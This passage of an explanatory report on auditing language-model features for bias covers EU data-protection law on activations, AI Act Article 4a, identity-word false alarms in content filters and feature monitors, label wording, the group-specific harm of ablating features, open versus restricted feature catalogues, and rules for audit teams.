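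None of the three EU rulings concerns a model's activations, so it remains unsettled whether a feature's activation on a user's text is personal data. The argument for treating it as personal data seems strong when a company stores the value with an account, because the company then holds information about an identifiable person. The argument is weaker when the value exists for a fraction of a second and nobody records it, but whether such a value counts as personal data matters little because the company is processing the user's text anyway.

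Removing names from an auditor's file of activations may not fully anonymize it, because natural language autoencoders can sometimes recover a prompt's words from its activations. It is safer to give stored activations the same protection as the text they came from.

The law may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data. The member states rejected this in the negotiating position they agreed in October 2026 (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). But their text includes a new article on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. According to Cornelißen (2026), *Daten-Omnibus*, such data would not count as personal for a third party who can't identify the people behind it. An independent researcher with a file of coded activations might therefore fall outside the GDPR, but anyone processing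 the same file on another organisation's behalf would remain under it.

The same text would let companies cite a "legitimate interest" when they process personal data for AI. *AI* (2026), by the privacy group noyb, calls this "digital expropriation". The member states want a narrower exception for sensitive data, covering only what ends up in training data incidentally. None of this is law yet. The European Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February 2027 (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

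### What the AI Act allows

To check whether a system treats ethnic groups differently, an auditor may need data on people's ethnicity, but Article 9 of the GDPR generally prohibits processing such data. The EU's AI Act originally made an exception for providers (the companies that develop a system) of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring or credit scoring. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that exception with a broader one, Article 4a. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

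Article 4a also covers deployers, the organisations that use a system, as well as systems and models that aren't high-risk. The regulation justifies this with the example of tools that score applications for public permits, where bias can keep some groups from using public services. In these added cases, the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The article doesn't oblige organisations to look for such bias.

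In every case the processing must be strictly necessary. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection authorities asked for that standard in January 2026, and SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* reports that the member states put it back into the draft. Six further conditions apply.

| Condition in Article 4a | Consequence for a feature audit |
|---|---|
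| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job | Begin with invented applicants and patients |
| Limits on re-use, strong security and pseudonymisation | Replace real names with codes before running the model |
| Strict, documented control of access | Log who opens which texts |
| No access by other parties | Don't paste real records into a public catalogue's search box |
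| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Delete the stored activations along with the texts |
| A written record of why the processing was necessary | Note which question the invented texts could not answer |

Most of a feature audit can meet the first condition because paired-prompt tests can use invented people instead of real records. Relabelling features on clinical text is harder to do without real records, since invented notes may lack the abbreviations and writing habits that make existing labels inaccurate.

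The ban on access by other parties complicates outside audits. Article 4a mentions only providers and deployers, and doesn't specify whether an auditor under contract counts as another party. The cautious approach is for the company to run the auditor's code on its own machines and share only group averages. A researcher with no contract needs a different legal basis, such as the GDPR's exception for scientific research, which depends partly on national law.

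### Flagging people who describe themselves

A content filter that relies on identity words will flag people who use those words to describe themselves. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) traced this problem to training data. In a set of comments by Wikipedia editors, the word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If a tenth of the comments were toxic, 60% of those containing "gay" would have been toxic (0.1 × 3% ÷ 0.5%). A classifier that learned to associate the word with toxicity would do well on that data, but would also flag "I am a gay man" in other text. Adding harmless text that contained the same words reduced the bias without making the classifier less accurate overall.

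Word blocklists have a similar effect on training text. To build C4, a large collection of web pages, Google's researchers dropped every page that contained a word from a list of obscene terms. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found that pages mentioning sexual orientations were among the most likely to be removed. When they read samples of the removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. The list also removed 42% of the pages in African American English, compared with 6% of those in White-aligned English.

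Replacing the list with a trained classifier doesn't necessarily solve this. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) ran common data filters on pages where website owners describe themselves. Some quality filters mostly selected for topic, and some English-language filters missed English from certain parts of the world.

A monitor built on features could flag the people it is meant to protect, even when a feature's label seems to fit the task. GPT-2 small has a feature that GPT-4o mini labelled "references to discrimination based on various characteristics such as race, sexual orientation, or disability". A company might choose such a feature to catch discriminatory messages. But according to the feature's Neuronpedia entry, the words it promotes most include "ethnicity", "nationality", "merit" and "whether", which would fit an equal-opportunities policy as well as a discriminatory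 message. The feature would presumably also be active when a disabled user complains about losing a job, so the monitor could flag the victim.

The remedy is to measure false alarms for each group before the monitor goes live. The auditor can write 200 harmless messages in which people mention an identity in passing, such as a deaf woman asking for a plumber who will text, and 200 matching messages without the identity. If the monitor flags none of the first set, its false-alarm rate on such messages is probably below 1.5%. If it flags 30 of the first set and 2 of the second, it is reacting to the identity, and raising the threshold may only hide that. A better fix is to require separate evidence of abuse, such as a threat, before the identity feature can affect the monitor's decision.

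### Labels and fixed categories

People copy a catalogue's labels into reports and code, where they can be mistaken for definitions. One feature on Neuronpedia has two labels. The first mentions "race or skin color, especially in discussions of discrimination". The second refers to "people of color and related discussions on social issues", which leaves out White people and ties everyone else to social issues. An auditor could test which label is more accurate by checking whether the feature activates on sentences about White people.

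The same feature promotes "slurs", "minorities", "oppressed" and "stereotypes". If a labeller put "slurs" in the label, the catalogue would attach an insult to a description of people. But omitting the word from the entry would hide evidence that an auditor needs. To avoid most of this problem, the label should describe the text that activates the feature, and a separate field should list the associations as facts about the model.

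Categories can cause harm even when the wording is careful. Several of the bias tests described earlier include only two genders, and some include only two races. Suppose an audit measures gender along $w = (1, 0)$, the difference between the average activations for men and women. If applications from non-binary people differ from the rest by $(0, 2)$, that difference does not change their value along $w$. The audit would record them as neutral, and removing $w$ would not affect any bias against them.

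Race has the same problem, and its categories also vary by country. An American scheme of four races has no obvious category for a Roma applicant in Slovakia, who may face more prejudice than anyone the scheme covers. Auditors should choose categories for the country where the system operates, use people's own descriptions when they have them, and list the groups they did not test. For small groups, comparing outputs directly will often be more informative than looking for a direction.

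### When suppressing a feature harms the group

A company that finds a harmful association involving a sensitive feature may want to switch that feature off for everyone. Doing so can make the model worse for the people the change was meant to protect. For example, rilpivirine, an HIV drug, can stop working properly when taken with omeprazole, a common heartburn medicine. A pharmacy chatbot with its HIV features switched off might fail to warn users about this interaction.

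The evidence for this risk is mostly indirect. Ablation made Gemma-2-9B give nearly the same level of education for very different professions, and steering made Qwen2.5-7B stop answering most questions about religion even when the text contained the answer. Neither experiment measured the quality of advice to real users. Still, an auditor can test for the harm fairly easily, by comparing questions on which the attribute matters with similar questions on which it doesn't:

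$$E = (A_g' - A_g) - (A_c' - A_c)$$

Here $A_g$ and $A_g'$ are the model's accuracy on the group's questions before and after the change, and $A_c$ and $A_c'$ are its accuracy on the comparison questions before and after. Suppose accuracy falls from 88% to 79% on questions about HIV medicines, but only from 88% to 86% on questions about diabetes medicines. Then $E$ is −9 − (−2) = −7 points, a loss specific to people with HIV that would barely show in the overall accuracy.

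If $E$ is clearly negative, the company should look for a narrower repair. A landlord's screening tool doesn't need a tenant's HIV status, so the simplest solution is to delete it from the application before the model reads it. The pharmacy chatbot does need this information, so it should keep its HIV features.

### Open and restricted catalogues

The best argument for open catalogues is that outsiders can find their many errors. Researchers found several of the wrong labels described earlier because they could look up the entries and run their own texts. Replication also depends on access, because a second dictionary for the same model may not contain the same feature. Another team therefore needs the exact dictionary and feature number, which Neuronpedia supplies with a link to each entry. If only vendors had catalogues, the public would have to trust the companies under audit.

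Limits on publication are most justified for the example texts. These come from web pages, so an excerpt may name a real person next to a diagnosis, and sorting excerpts by feature makes these excerpts easier to find. Steering tools also let someone deliberately make a model more prejudiced.

The CJEU's Lithuanian ruling suggests weighing these arguments separately for each field. The ethics commission said it had to publish the declarations because it lacked the staff to check them all. The Court replied that a lack of resources can't justify interfering with fundamental rights, and that publishing most of the data was a much more serious interference than having the commission check it. But it accepted that publication could be justified for some items, such as gifts worth more than €150. A feature catalogue is very different from a register of named officials, but the same approach works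 well here.

Under that approach, a catalogue should publish a feature's number, direction, density, label and test results, and the words it promotes, because these describe the model. Its publishers need to screen example texts for personal details or replace them with invented texts that activate the feature about as strongly.

Removing whole features, as Goodfire may have done, is harder to defend, because a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model lacks the association. Removal also gives little protection when the model is open, since anyone with enough computing power can train another dictionary. If a publisher withholds an entry, it should keep the feature's number in the catalogue and note that the entry was withheld. Outsiders usually have no catalogue for closed models, so giving vetted auditors access would be a clear improvement.

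### Handling rules

An audit team can turn most of this into rules that it agrees before the work starts:

1. Use invented texts wherever they can answer the question. Store those containing slurs separately, with a warning, and keep the test set off the open web so that it doesn't end up in training data.
2. Process real records only on machines that the company controls. This applies to labelling too, because sending excerpts to a commercial language model gives another party access to them. An open model running locally can write the labels instead.
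3. Name the people who may read real texts, and log each time they do. Whoever reads the texts should not hold the key that links codes to names.
4. Set a deletion date in advance, and apply it to activations, labelling prompts and backups as well as the texts. Keep the code, feature numbers, invented texts and group averages, so that others can repeat the work.
5. Ban any use of the audit's features or probes for pricing, advertising or moderation without a new review.
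6. Word labels as descriptions of text: "mentions of HIV", never "HIV-positive people". Record which model wrote the label, and on what kind of text anyone has tested it.
7. Pay people from the groups concerned to review the categories, test texts and labels before the audit, and the findings before publication. Ask several from each group, since they will sometimes disagree, and record the disagreement.

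Representative organisations such as the European Disability Forum could help to find reviewers. The forum's *EDF Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026) already discusses using sensitive data to detect bias. Reviewers should be allowed to change a label or reject a test text, but not to remove a result.
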